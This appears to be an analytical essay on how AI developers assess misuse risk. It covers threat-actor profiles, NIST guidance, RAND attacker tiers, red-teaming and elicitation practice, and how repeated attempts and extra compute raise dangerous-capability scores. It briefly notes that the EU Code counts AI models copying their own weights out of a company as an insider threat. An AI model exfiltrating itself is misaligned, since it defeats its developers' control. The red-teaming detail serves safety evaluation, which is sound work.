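# Unknown attackers and unforeseen uses in AI misuse risk assessment

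## What does a misuse risk assessment estimate, and what can it not know?

A misuse risk assessment estimates how much harm people could deliberately do with an AI model and how likely they are to do it. Developers make these assessments before they release a model, and legislators have begun to rely on them. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations.

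When a developer releases a model that writes software and answers questions about biology, nearly all of its customers will use it to fix bugs, study for exams or plan ordinary experiments. A few may want to break into a company's network or make a weapon. The developer often can't remove the skills those few would need without removing them for everyone else, since a programmer has to find a flaw to repair it, just as an intruder has to find it to exploit it. So before the release, the developer has to judge how much harm those few could do, even though it doesn't know their names, training or plans.

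The model here is general-purpose, meaning that its developer trained it on broad data and it can do many kinds of task, including some the developer never considered. A threat actor is a person, group or state that might deliberately use the model to cause harm. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and checking who the users are. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") have been published so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Once the weights are public, the developer loses most of its control over how the model is altered and used.

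Assessors also describe what a model adds in terms of uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the other tools available, such as a search engine, a textbook or last year's model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible without it. Researchers can measure uplift in a trial by giving some people the model and others only the alternatives. They can't measure marginal risk this way before release, because it concerns harm in the world, and most of what determines that harm lies outside the trial.

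### Capability and risk

A high score on a biology test shows what a model can do, but whether anyone gets hurt also depends on many other things. According to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), misuse risk depends partly on malicious people's motives, resources and constraints, on the products that other companies build around the model, and on society's defences. Harm to the public often follows only when somebody completes a whole chain of tasks, and the model may help with just a few of them. The rest can require equipment, materials or a means of distribution. Controls on dangerous materials may affect the real risk far more than the model's capabilities do, and an attacker may already have a better tool.

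None of this is necessarily reassuring. A model that helps at the one step where attackers usually fail could add more risk than a model that does well at all the others. NIST also says a model can add risk by making attacks cheaper, allowing them on a larger scale, or letting more people take part, even if it gives the most skilled attackers nothing new.

The risk a new model adds depends on how many people attempt an attack as well as how much the model helps them. In an invented example, 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack and 1 in 100 succeeds, which gives an expected 0.2 successful attacks a year. A new model doubles the chance of success to 2 in 100 and draws in another 20 groups with the same chance. The expected number rises to 0.8 a year (40 × 0.02), so the marginal risk is 0.6. A developer that measured the increase in the chance of success perfectly, but assumed that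 the number of groups would stay at 20, would estimate the marginal risk at 0.2, a third of the true figure, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

Marginal risk is a poor guide to how much danger has built up over several releases. NIST wants assessors to count existing models among the tools that threat actors already have, which is sensible for a decision about a single release. But if five developers release similar models one after another, the later developers can each truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the total risk may have grown a lot since before the first release.

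### The assessment, step by step

The guidelines, also numbered AI 800-1, are still a draft. According to NIST's January 2025 announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second version drew on comments from more than 70 experts, put more emphasis on marginal risk, addressed open-weight models and added long appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. Comments closed on 15 March 2025. NIST still listed the second version among its current drafts on 2 March 2026, and the news listing of the responsible NIST centre showed no final version in early December 2026.

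That centre, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It now writes "super intelligence" or SI where it used to write AI. Its newer drafts cover parts of the assessment process. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers automated tests, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, released on 24 November 2026, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. AI 800-1 is therefore best read as unfinished advice on what a careful assessor would do, and not as evidence of what developers do.

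The advice covers general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It covers these models even if their developers have added safeguards.

The assessment starts before the model exists, when the developer forecasts what it will be able to do by looking at what NIST calls proxy models, which are models already in use with similar abilities. For the coding-and-biology model, the obvious proxy is the developer's previous release. The developer can check how often people have misused it, whether it was useful for real tasks that could do harm, and whether its safeguards held. Widely used and well-studied proxies give the best evidence, but a much weaker model can also be informative. If it already poses some misuse risk,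 the stronger model needs testing for the same risk. The forecast gets less reliable as the gap between the proxy and the planned model widens. If the developer can't rule out that the model will need stronger protection, it should consider testing more often during development and planning for more safeguards.

Next the developer writes threat profiles, each describing a threat actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, and the harm that would follow. NIST also includes how much the model would help with each task. One ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a state might both want a model that finds software vulnerabilities automatically, but they would use it differently. The developer should also record why it believes the profiles cover enough of the possible threats. This is hard to show, because the developer cannot tell from a list of known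 threats how many are missing.

For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, using numbers where possible and words otherwise. The developer considers attackers' motives, how many people might try, the physical obstacles they face, the tools they already have, and how well prepared society is to defend itself. NIST also suggests comparing past predictions about proxy models with what happened once those models were in use. This comparison is valuable because it is one of the few points in the process where an assessor can check whether earlier estimates were accurate.

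All of this happens before there is a finished model to test. Measurement begins once the model is at least partly trained. The developer can run cheap automated tests to see whether a dangerous ability is clearly absent, and move to slower, more precise ones if the answer is unclear. Testers need to work at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. If they don't try hard enough, the model will look safer than it is. The developer also brings in a red team, people who play the attacker to test the model or its safeguards. NIST has advice for red teams with fewer resources than the attackers they imitate.

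Mitigation means choosing safeguards in proportion to the risk, testing again with them in place, and estimating the risk that remains. If too much remains, the developer changes or delays the release. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists five practices in current use: filtering the training data, further training after the main run, monitoring, control over who gets access, and evaluation before release. Evaluation is on the list because it informs the conditions of release and the design of the other four practices, though it doesn't block anything by itself.

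The developer also has to protect the model from thieves and from insiders. Insiders are people whose job or status already gives them access to a model, a laboratory, a network or restricted materials. If a developer plans to manage misuse risk by keeping a model confidential, NIST advises building it only once the risk of theft is low enough.

After release, the developer monitors its own service for misuse, asks the platforms that host the model to do the same, gives outsiders a way to report problems, and plans how to respond to incidents. It uses what it learns to update the threat profiles and inform the forecast for the next model. NIST also wants developers to publish regular reports on how they assessed and managed the risk.

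### Four things the developer does not know

A developer could follow every one of these steps conscientiously and still be ignorant of four things.

Assessors don't know who the attackers are. A company that runs its model as an online service sees accounts and requests, and can only infer intentions from them. With an open-weight model, it may not see even those. Assessors following the guidelines need the number of malicious actors and their willingness to act, but nobody has a register of either.

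Assessors don't know what skills and tools attackers have, and attackers have good reason to keep these secret. An attacker might hold private data, specialised software or a second AI model, and might combine any of these with the new release. Uplift depends heavily on these resources and skills, so an answer that is worthless to an expert may be decisive for someone stuck on that point. NIST lists the difficulty of imitating threat actors among the main challenges in the field, for two reasons. An organisation may lack the time, infrastructure or niche expertise that a real attacker has. A faithful imitation may also be too dangerous or unethical, since testers can't make a volatile substance or hurt real people to see whether the model helps.

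Assessors also don't know the model's end use, meaning what people will actually do with it, whether or not the developer intended or foresaw it. The first challenge on NIST's list is that general-purpose models work in many domains and products that the developer never expressly considered. This makes misuse hard to anticipate. It also makes misuse hard to measure and monitor, because testers and monitoring teams need some idea of what to look for. For example, a test of whether the model helps with hacking measures only that kind of misuse.

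Finally, assessors don't know how the attackers, their tools and their aims will change after release. Adaptive attackers change their methods, tools or targets in response to defences. People also get better at using a model with experience, and they tell each other what works. Defenders can benefit from change too, if software companies fix the flaws that the model can find or suppliers screen their customers better. The risk can therefore rise above or fall below the estimate made at release.

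The remaining challenges on the list mostly concern the model and the tests. More training data, computing power or parameters often improve a model, but they are a poor guide to whether it will have a particular dangerous ability. Results on one task may not carry over to a seemingly similar one, and a simple test can suggest a danger that a more realistic test fails to confirm. Experts on chemical and biological weapons are scarce, and much of what they know is secret. Safeguards are often brittle, and there are few ways to check whether they are adequate in real conditions. These problems are serious, but time, money and access to the right experts can reduce them because assessors can study the model, which they cannot do with most of the attackers.

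### Known odds and unknown odds

NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability that a harm occurs and the size of that harm. This definition works well when somebody can supply the probability. A casino can calculate the odds on a roulette wheel from the wheel's design, and a car insurer can estimate the rate of theft from past records. Economists often use "risk" for cases like these and "uncertainty" for cases where there is no sound basis for the odds, a distinction they associate with Frank Knight's work of the 1920s. The problem is worse when nobody can even list the possible outcomes.

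The coding-and-biology model raises all of these at once. Fraudsters make frequent attempts, so a developer with good monitoring might estimate how often they will misuse the new model from how often they misused the old one. For a small group planning a biological attack, the developer can describe the harm, but there are few past cases and none involving this model, so any probability is a judgement. The developer can't assign a probability to a use that nobody has thought of.

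It seems that a person can always state a probability as a degree of belief, meaning the odds at which they would bet, and that a developer who releases a model has acted as if some probability were low enough, whether or not anyone wrote it down. But the number is hard to check. Two careful experts could put the chance of the same attack at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and there might be no record that showed which was closer. For uses missing from the list, the most they could do is assign a single probability to "something else", which gives the developer little idea of what to test or block.

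NIST suggests addressing this problem with a safety margin, which an assessor adds because the true risk may exceed the measured one. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain, and it can allow for attackers who have more time than the red team had or who learn more after release. NIST doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The margin also has to be added to an estimate, and the assessment has no estimate for a use it didn't list. For such a use, the developer depends on noticing the misuse once it begins and still being able to respond. Both are easier if the developer limits access at first. Once the weights are public, the developer has very little ability to withdraw the model.

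## Whom do assessors imagine as the attacker?

NIST advises developers to write their threat profiles before they test anything. Most developers have published much less detailed profiles, which appear in their frontier safety policies, the rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. These policies usually contain capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. A threshold often mentions a person. For example, a developer promises to act once its model could help somebody make a biological weapon, so when it has to act depends heavily on who that person is.

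### What developers have published

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects every description of an attacker in twelve developers' policies as of 21 April 2026. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Magic, a company that makes coding models, gave the most detailed description of an attacker. Its policy mentions a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months, uses $1 million of computing power and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could work from this because it specifies the kind of person to recruit, how long to give them and how much computing to pay for.

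Most of the others are harder to use. Google DeepMind's policy refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN weapons and "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks. Meta's has several levels, from small cells with low or moderate skill to a group with "extensive resources". Microsoft ties its CBRN levels to education (a PhD for an expert, a STEM education for someone of medium skill), but for cyberattacks it mostly writes only "low-skilled". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and elsewhere mentions only terrorists and professional hackers. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker, and Anthropic and xAI describe none for cyberattacks.

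The meaning of "well-resourced" matters because the term could cover both a group with $100,000 and a group with $100 million, and testers who imitate one learn little about the other. Several of these developers also promise realistic tests. OpenAI, for instance, wants its testers to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. Nobody can check that promise without knowing which attackers OpenAI has in mind. Zhang gives the example of how many tries a model should get at a task. Whether 5 or 100 is realistic depends on the attacker's time and money.

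Zhang's survey covers only public policies, and developers may have fuller attacker profiles in internal documents. The biggest gap is probably among developers that had no policy to survey. DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little about the attackers they worry about, although they give up the most control over their models by releasing the weights.

On 26 May 2026, five weeks after Zhang's cut-off, Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained that the new version would better track the threat it was concerned about. In April the policy had referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), refers to a "well-resourced team". A footnote makes this vague label usable by giving the example of a programme with millions of dollars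 and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December 2026.

The OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* that Zhang surveyed dates from April 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but kept the older document as the foundation. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Google DeepMind wording above dates from September 2025 and the Meta wording from 8 April 2026.

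A small edit to the description of an attacker can change what a developer has to build. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers the security standard for its more dangerous models had to protect against. The original footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Anthropic's record of the change, the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic could then meet the standard, which kept the same name, while defending against fewer people.

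Anthropic and OpenAI also measure help against different baselines, so both could report "significant help" and mean quite different amounts. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on what the team could do with the new model that it couldn't do with the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's threshold for novices is based on a comparison with people who have the tools of 2021, according to the wording quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version.

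### Attackers by size and budget

Computer security specialists have traditionally described attackers more precisely. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a five-tier scale of "operational capacity" (OC) for attempts to steal a model's weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, used the same tiers to study the theft of research know-how.

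| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
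| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure built over decades |

The tiers describe operations, so the same people can appear in more than one. Experienced hackers count as OC1 when they launch untargeted attacks across the internet. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. Each tier also includes the capabilities of the tiers below it.

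That makes the scale easy to use, because a developer can pick the most capable operation it wants to stop and look up the matching security level. RAND admits that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in funding, skill, staff, access and infrastructure. The problem is most obvious at OC3, which includes both a ten-person criminal gang and a disgruntled employee. The employee already has inside access but lacks the money and tools of the gang, which would have to break in. RAND put them together because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the defences only partly overlap.

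The EU's Code of Practice defines outside attackers and insiders separately. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, which the European Commission released in July 2025. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This is nearly the same as the OC3 definition, except that it gives the budget in euros and leaves out insiders. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models that copy their own weights out of the company. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a company that follows the Code must set a security goal and specify which threat actors its protections should stop. Someone outside the company could then ask whether those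 protections would hold up against ten professionals for several months, which is a more useful question than whether they are "strong".

These definitions describe the people who steal a model, who may not be the people who misuse it. Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model at the OC3 level. This is plausible for a small group acting alone, but less convincing if someone more capable steals the weights and passes them on.

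### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang wants developers to describe the people who might misuse a model with similar precision, but without putting them all on one scale. The proposal has six attributes, each with its own tiers:

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Uses existing products | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds software around models | Alters the weights | Extends what the field thinks possible |
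| Prior domain knowledge | None | Can follow a protocol | Can plan an approach | Can carry out and troubleshoot work alone | Has intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to 4 | About 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institutional knowledge |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available | Restricted or institutional access | Owned and purpose-built | Large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
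| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Domain knowledge means what the attacker knows about biology, chemistry or hacking before asking the model anything. Zhang separates it from technical sophistication because a person can have either without the other, as when a skilled chemist is bad with AI software. The higher tiers also require tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and can't easily write down. Infrastructure is what the attacker already controls, and money determines what else they could buy.

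The tiers for money and time are based on past attacks. A study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than Zhang's $50,000 threshold. The attacks of September 11 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them near the top of the third tier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent roughly $69 million on its sarin programme. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are so few cases like Aum Shinrikyo's.

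For time, Zhang used a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which only 272 had usable dates. A quarter of those took up to 20 days to prepare and another quarter took more than 285. The cyber figures measure how long intruders stay in a network before somebody notices them (a median of 14 days in 2025), not how long they prepare. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both as rough proxies. The boundaries are reasonable, but an attacker who takes 31 days is the same kind of threat as one who takes 30.

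### One extremist cell, two evaluations

Suppose a developer is worried about a cell of four extremists who want to use its model to plan a biological attack. They use AI only through ordinary chat products (tier 1 for technical sophistication). They have some general science education and can follow a protocol (tier 2 for knowledge). They share the work (tier 1 for organisation) and have no special facilities (tier 1 for infrastructure). They have $20,000 (tier 2) and are willing to spend four months (tier 4).

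The attacker profile determines much of the evaluation's design. The developer recruits people with some science education but no specialist training, and gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet. They do harmless tasks that require skills similar to those the cell would need. Those with the model use the ordinary chat product, because the cell can't modify a model, and no one can spend more than the cell has. Participants also need more than an afternoon, because people take the first hours of an unfamiliar test to find their way around, and the cell would have months to get past that stage.

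If one of the four had instead spent years in a microbiology laboratory and could carry out and troubleshoot experiments alone, the cell would move from tier 2 to tier 4 for knowledge, with everything else unchanged.

The developer now needs new participants with laboratory experience, both in the group that uses the model and in the group that doesn't, or it will mistake their training for the model's help. Many of the original tasks must also be dropped, because a question that stumps a beginner is routine for a microbiologist. The useful tasks now involve planning a long project and working out why something failed. If the developer also runs an automated test in which the model works alone, Zhang suggests supplying the steps this cell could already do. Otherwise the model might fail at a step for which the cell didn't need its help.

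The chat product and the spending limit don't change, which is the advantage of having separate attributes. With a single scale, the developer might have moved the cell from "low" to "medium" and given the testers more computing power, which has nothing to do with what changed.

Suppose instead that 5 in 100 beginners complete the tasks without the model and 20 in 100 with it, while the experienced participants go from 70 to 80. The beginners gain 15 percentage points and the experienced participants only 10, but with the model the experienced participants are still four times as likely to succeed. Which group should worry the developer more depends partly on how many people of each kind there are, which the six attributes don't cover.

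### Do explicit profiles help?

The main reason to record the assumed attacker is to let readers compare assessments. If one company tests its model with undergraduates and another uses people with PhDs, their results can seem to measure the same risk when they don't. Zhang points to a similar problem among agencies that rate companies on environmental and social conduct. Ratings from six agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in what the agencies chose to count explained 38% of the divergence. The researchers who found this had to build a common framework afterwards to compare the ratings.

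A profile is more useful if the developer commits to it before seeing any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Otherwise the developer can run the test and then decide that it represented whichever attacker makes the result look best. Zhang proposes that developers put the profiles in their safety policies, and that an outside body check each model's tests against them and keep a public register that would show which combinations nobody had tested.

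The table allows 12,500 different attacker profiles (five tiers for each of five attributes and four for infrastructure), but a developer might manage only a handful of serious human trials. The developer still has to choose which profiles to test, and the table doesn't show which attackers matter most.

Zhang argues that a standard wouldn't force developers who disagree about who is dangerous into a false consensus, because a shared vocabulary doesn't require shared conclusions. One developer can worry about lone graduates and another about state programmes, and a reader can see that they disagree. I think this is right, because companies can fill in the same six attributes differently. But it holds only if they use the tiers in the same way, and Zhang's own examples raise doubts about this. Zhang puts a radicalised researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer products in tier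 2 for technical sophistication, although that tier is for people who run their own models. Zhang also puts a criminal gang that rents its infrastructure in the tier for attackers who own theirs. These are small slips, but if the person who wrote the tiers can make them, two companies probably will too. A next step would be to give several assessors the same descriptions and see how often they choose the same tiers.

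A more serious worry is that assessors all agree on the same familiar attackers. Zhang's tiers draw heavily on past terrorism and crime, and those records overrepresent attackers who were caught or at least noticed. RAND warns of this problem in its own field, where many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. An assessor who relied only on detected operations would therefore underestimate what the best attackers can do. RAND's experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the profiles are least reliable for the most capable attackers.

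This is also the main difference between a profile and MITRE ATT&CK, the best-known catalogue of attacker behaviour in cybersecurity. ATT&CK organises the tactics and techniques that intruders have used in real incidents, and a company can imitate them to look for holes in its network's defences. When a developer is about to release a new model, the attackers of interest may not have done anything yet, so there is no behaviour to catalogue. A profile can still describe them, but it rests on somebody's judgement that such attackers could exist rather than on recorded incidents.

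Assessors can combine the two approaches. RAND drew on ATT&CK when it listed 38 ways to steal model weights, but used its own structure to focus on weight theft and avoid extra terminology. It looked for real examples of each method, but also included a few that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely. Assessors could treat attacker profiles the same way, marking which parts come from actual cases and which are guesses.

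Profiles also go out of date, particularly when they measure attackers in people and months. RAND's wording allows for this to some extent, because OC3 includes any operation "comparable to" ten professionals. Two people with a team of capable AI agents could qualify, but an assessor who remembers the tier as "a gang of ten" may overlook them. Zhang included tiers for attacks that take less than a day or less than a week because AI may shorten the preparation. The thresholds need updating as well. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. Later that month, it was rewriting the framework that defined those capabilities.

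Attackers can also buy or borrow what they lack, and I find this the hardest problem for Zhang's approach. Zhang treats the six attributes as independent, which makes it convenient to design tests for any combination, but attackers spend money to get the other five. They can hire a specialist, rent equipment or pay an employee for access. The cell with $20,000 and four months might have moved out of tier 1 for infrastructure by the end. A small budget for one operation may also conceal a very capable attacker. RAND points out that a state that has already developed an attack tool can use it again for much less than it cost to build.

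A developer can deal with some of this by giving a range of tiers, which Zhang allows, or by writing a second profile for what the attacker could plausibly obtain in the time available. The developer should also add the attacker's motive, which isn't one of the six attributes. Two cells with identical skills and money could pose very different risks if only one is willing to kill thousands of people.

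Testers can profile an attacker well and still lack the attacker's abilities. Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 goal, since archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, that it might in future need to stop people more sophisticated than its existing testing methods could simulate.

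## How can a test stand in for an attacker with better tools?

Suppose a developer is worried about a criminal group with six months, $1 million and private hacking software. The developer's testers have three weeks, standard tools and dozens of other tests to run. If the model doesn't help the testers break into a practice network, it may still help the criminals, who have more time and better tools.

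Testers often use less computing power than an attacker could. A developer has to run each model on many tasks, several times each, so it limits how long the model can work on any one. An attacker may care about a single target and can spend the whole budget on it. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr) gives the example of WeirdML, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with 19 machine learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours, which is hundreds of dollars of labour, but a run by an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) costs at most a few dollars.

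Attackers may also have knowledge, data or software that the testers have never seen. Tests of agents depend on a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and feeds results back to it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a benchmark's scaffold is only one possible configuration and that attackers might build a better one.

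A developer's testers may also be far too capable to stand in for a lone beginner. The developer has versions of the model that no customer can use, the staff who trained it, and more computing power than nearly any criminal.

### Which attacker each test represents

In an automated test, software gives the model questions or tasks and scores the results. For one well-known set, according to Zhang, PhD-level virologists developed 322 questions about virology experiments. A high score is evidence about an attacker who asks one clear question and can use the answer. It is much weaker evidence about someone who asks the wrong question or needs repeated help because the experiment keeps failing.

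In other automated tests, the model gets a computer and works alone. A common type is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. These tests represent an attacker who picks the target and pays for the computing but contributes nothing else. A skilled attacker would help when the model got stuck.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing models' dangerous capabilities, describes its attacker more clearly than most automated tests do. The assumed attacker has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and can question a commercial model repeatedly.

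An expert red team represents an attacker with the same training as the people the developer hired. Experts can ask follow-up questions, change their approach and notice when an answer is subtly wrong. But they obey the law and stop when their contract ends. NIST advises developers to give them a clear goal and a reason to reach it, to protect them from legal liability, and to tell them at least as much about the model as an attacker would know.

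Developers also test versions of a model without safeguards, which stand in for an attacker who has defeated the safeguards or who has the weights and can alter them. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several copies from different points in training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score that any copy achieved. This avoids a common mistake in automated tests, which can score a refusal as a lack of ability. A more determined attacker could train the model further to cause harm. OpenAI simulated this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

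### Making up the difference

NIST offers two remedies when testers have fewer resources than the attacker. The first is to account for the gap when interpreting the results. If the testers spent $10 per attempt and the attacker could spend $1,000, the developer should assume the measured score is too low. NIST doesn't say by how much, so the correction usually becomes part of a safety margin.

The second way is to compensate during the test by giving the testers extra resources, more access to the model or an easier task. The testers with three weeks might get a version that never refuses, and start from a point that the criminals would need two months to reach. If they still fail, the developer has more reason to think the criminals would fail too. But nobody knows whether removing the safeguards makes up for five missing months, and removing them can't replace private software that the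 testers don't know about.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes this comparison a requirement for the companies that sign it. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety chapter. Under Appendix 3, a developer must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and its testers must be able to get at least as much out of the model as the misuse actors in each risk scenario could. Their tests must also match how people are likely to use the model, including the tools they will connect to it.

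Under the same appendix, testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. It gives 20 business days, or about a month, as a suitable minimum for most risks, whereas the most patient attackers in Zhang's scheme have more than six months. The duty to match attackers also depends on the scenarios the developer writes, so a developer that imagines only weak attackers has little to match beyond the state of the art.

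In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, compared eight developers' published practice with Appendix 3, using one recent model from each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation. Anthropic reported using flexible token limits, prompts revised after studying failures, and model versions without safeguards in its CBRN tests. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges, and said it used scaffolds and custom training where relevant, but did not specify in which tests.

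The entry is "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have done more than they published. But if one of them reports a low score, a reader can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers didn't try very hard.

### When an attacker can try again

The number of attempts can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of failing n times in a row is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100.

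Testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, but they choose different values of k. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used 12 attempts in its tests of o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same imaginary model would score about 22% with 12 attempts and 45% with 30.

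Real attempts are often not independent. A success rate can average 2% even when it differs greatly between targets. In the extreme case, the model always finds a flaw in 2% of systems and never finds one in the other 98%. It succeeds in 2% of attempts, but trying the same system 100 times is no better than trying it once. In a less extreme case, 10% of systems are vulnerable, and each attempt on one of those succeeds 20% of the time. The average is again 2%, but even after 100 attempts per system, the attacker gets into only about 10% of them.

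A failed attempt can also change the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that keep a record, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. An attacker can try a resettable target as often as the budget allows, but may get only one good chance at a target that keeps a record. Dependence between attempts can also help attackers, because they can learn from a failure or practise on a copy first.

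Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can recognise success. This is usually easy in hacking, where the attacker either gets access or doesn't. But suppose a model writes 100 laboratory procedures, two of which would work, and the attacker can't tell which. Choosing one at random gives a 2% chance of success, the same as with a single attempt, and trying them all would take materials and time.

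An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of telling models whether their answers are correct. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers to the same task. In one condition the models learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they learned only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with the feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3-point gain is a generous estimate, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was right, including one the model later abandoned. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and on two of the other benchmarks, the feedback made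 no statistically significant difference to whether models eventually succeeded.

### What more computing time and better tools add

Attackers can also let each attempt run longer. Testers measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In tests run with the security company Irregular and described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), UK AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and UK AISI suggested that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

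Attempts at the highest limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At $10 each, 100 attempts would cost about $1,000, which is the boundary of Zhang's lowest tier for money. The cost is a bigger problem for testers, who have to repeat the attempts on many tasks. UK AISI also cautioned that it had too few attempts to estimate exact success rates.

A low token limit affects long tasks most. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours and that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, here meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

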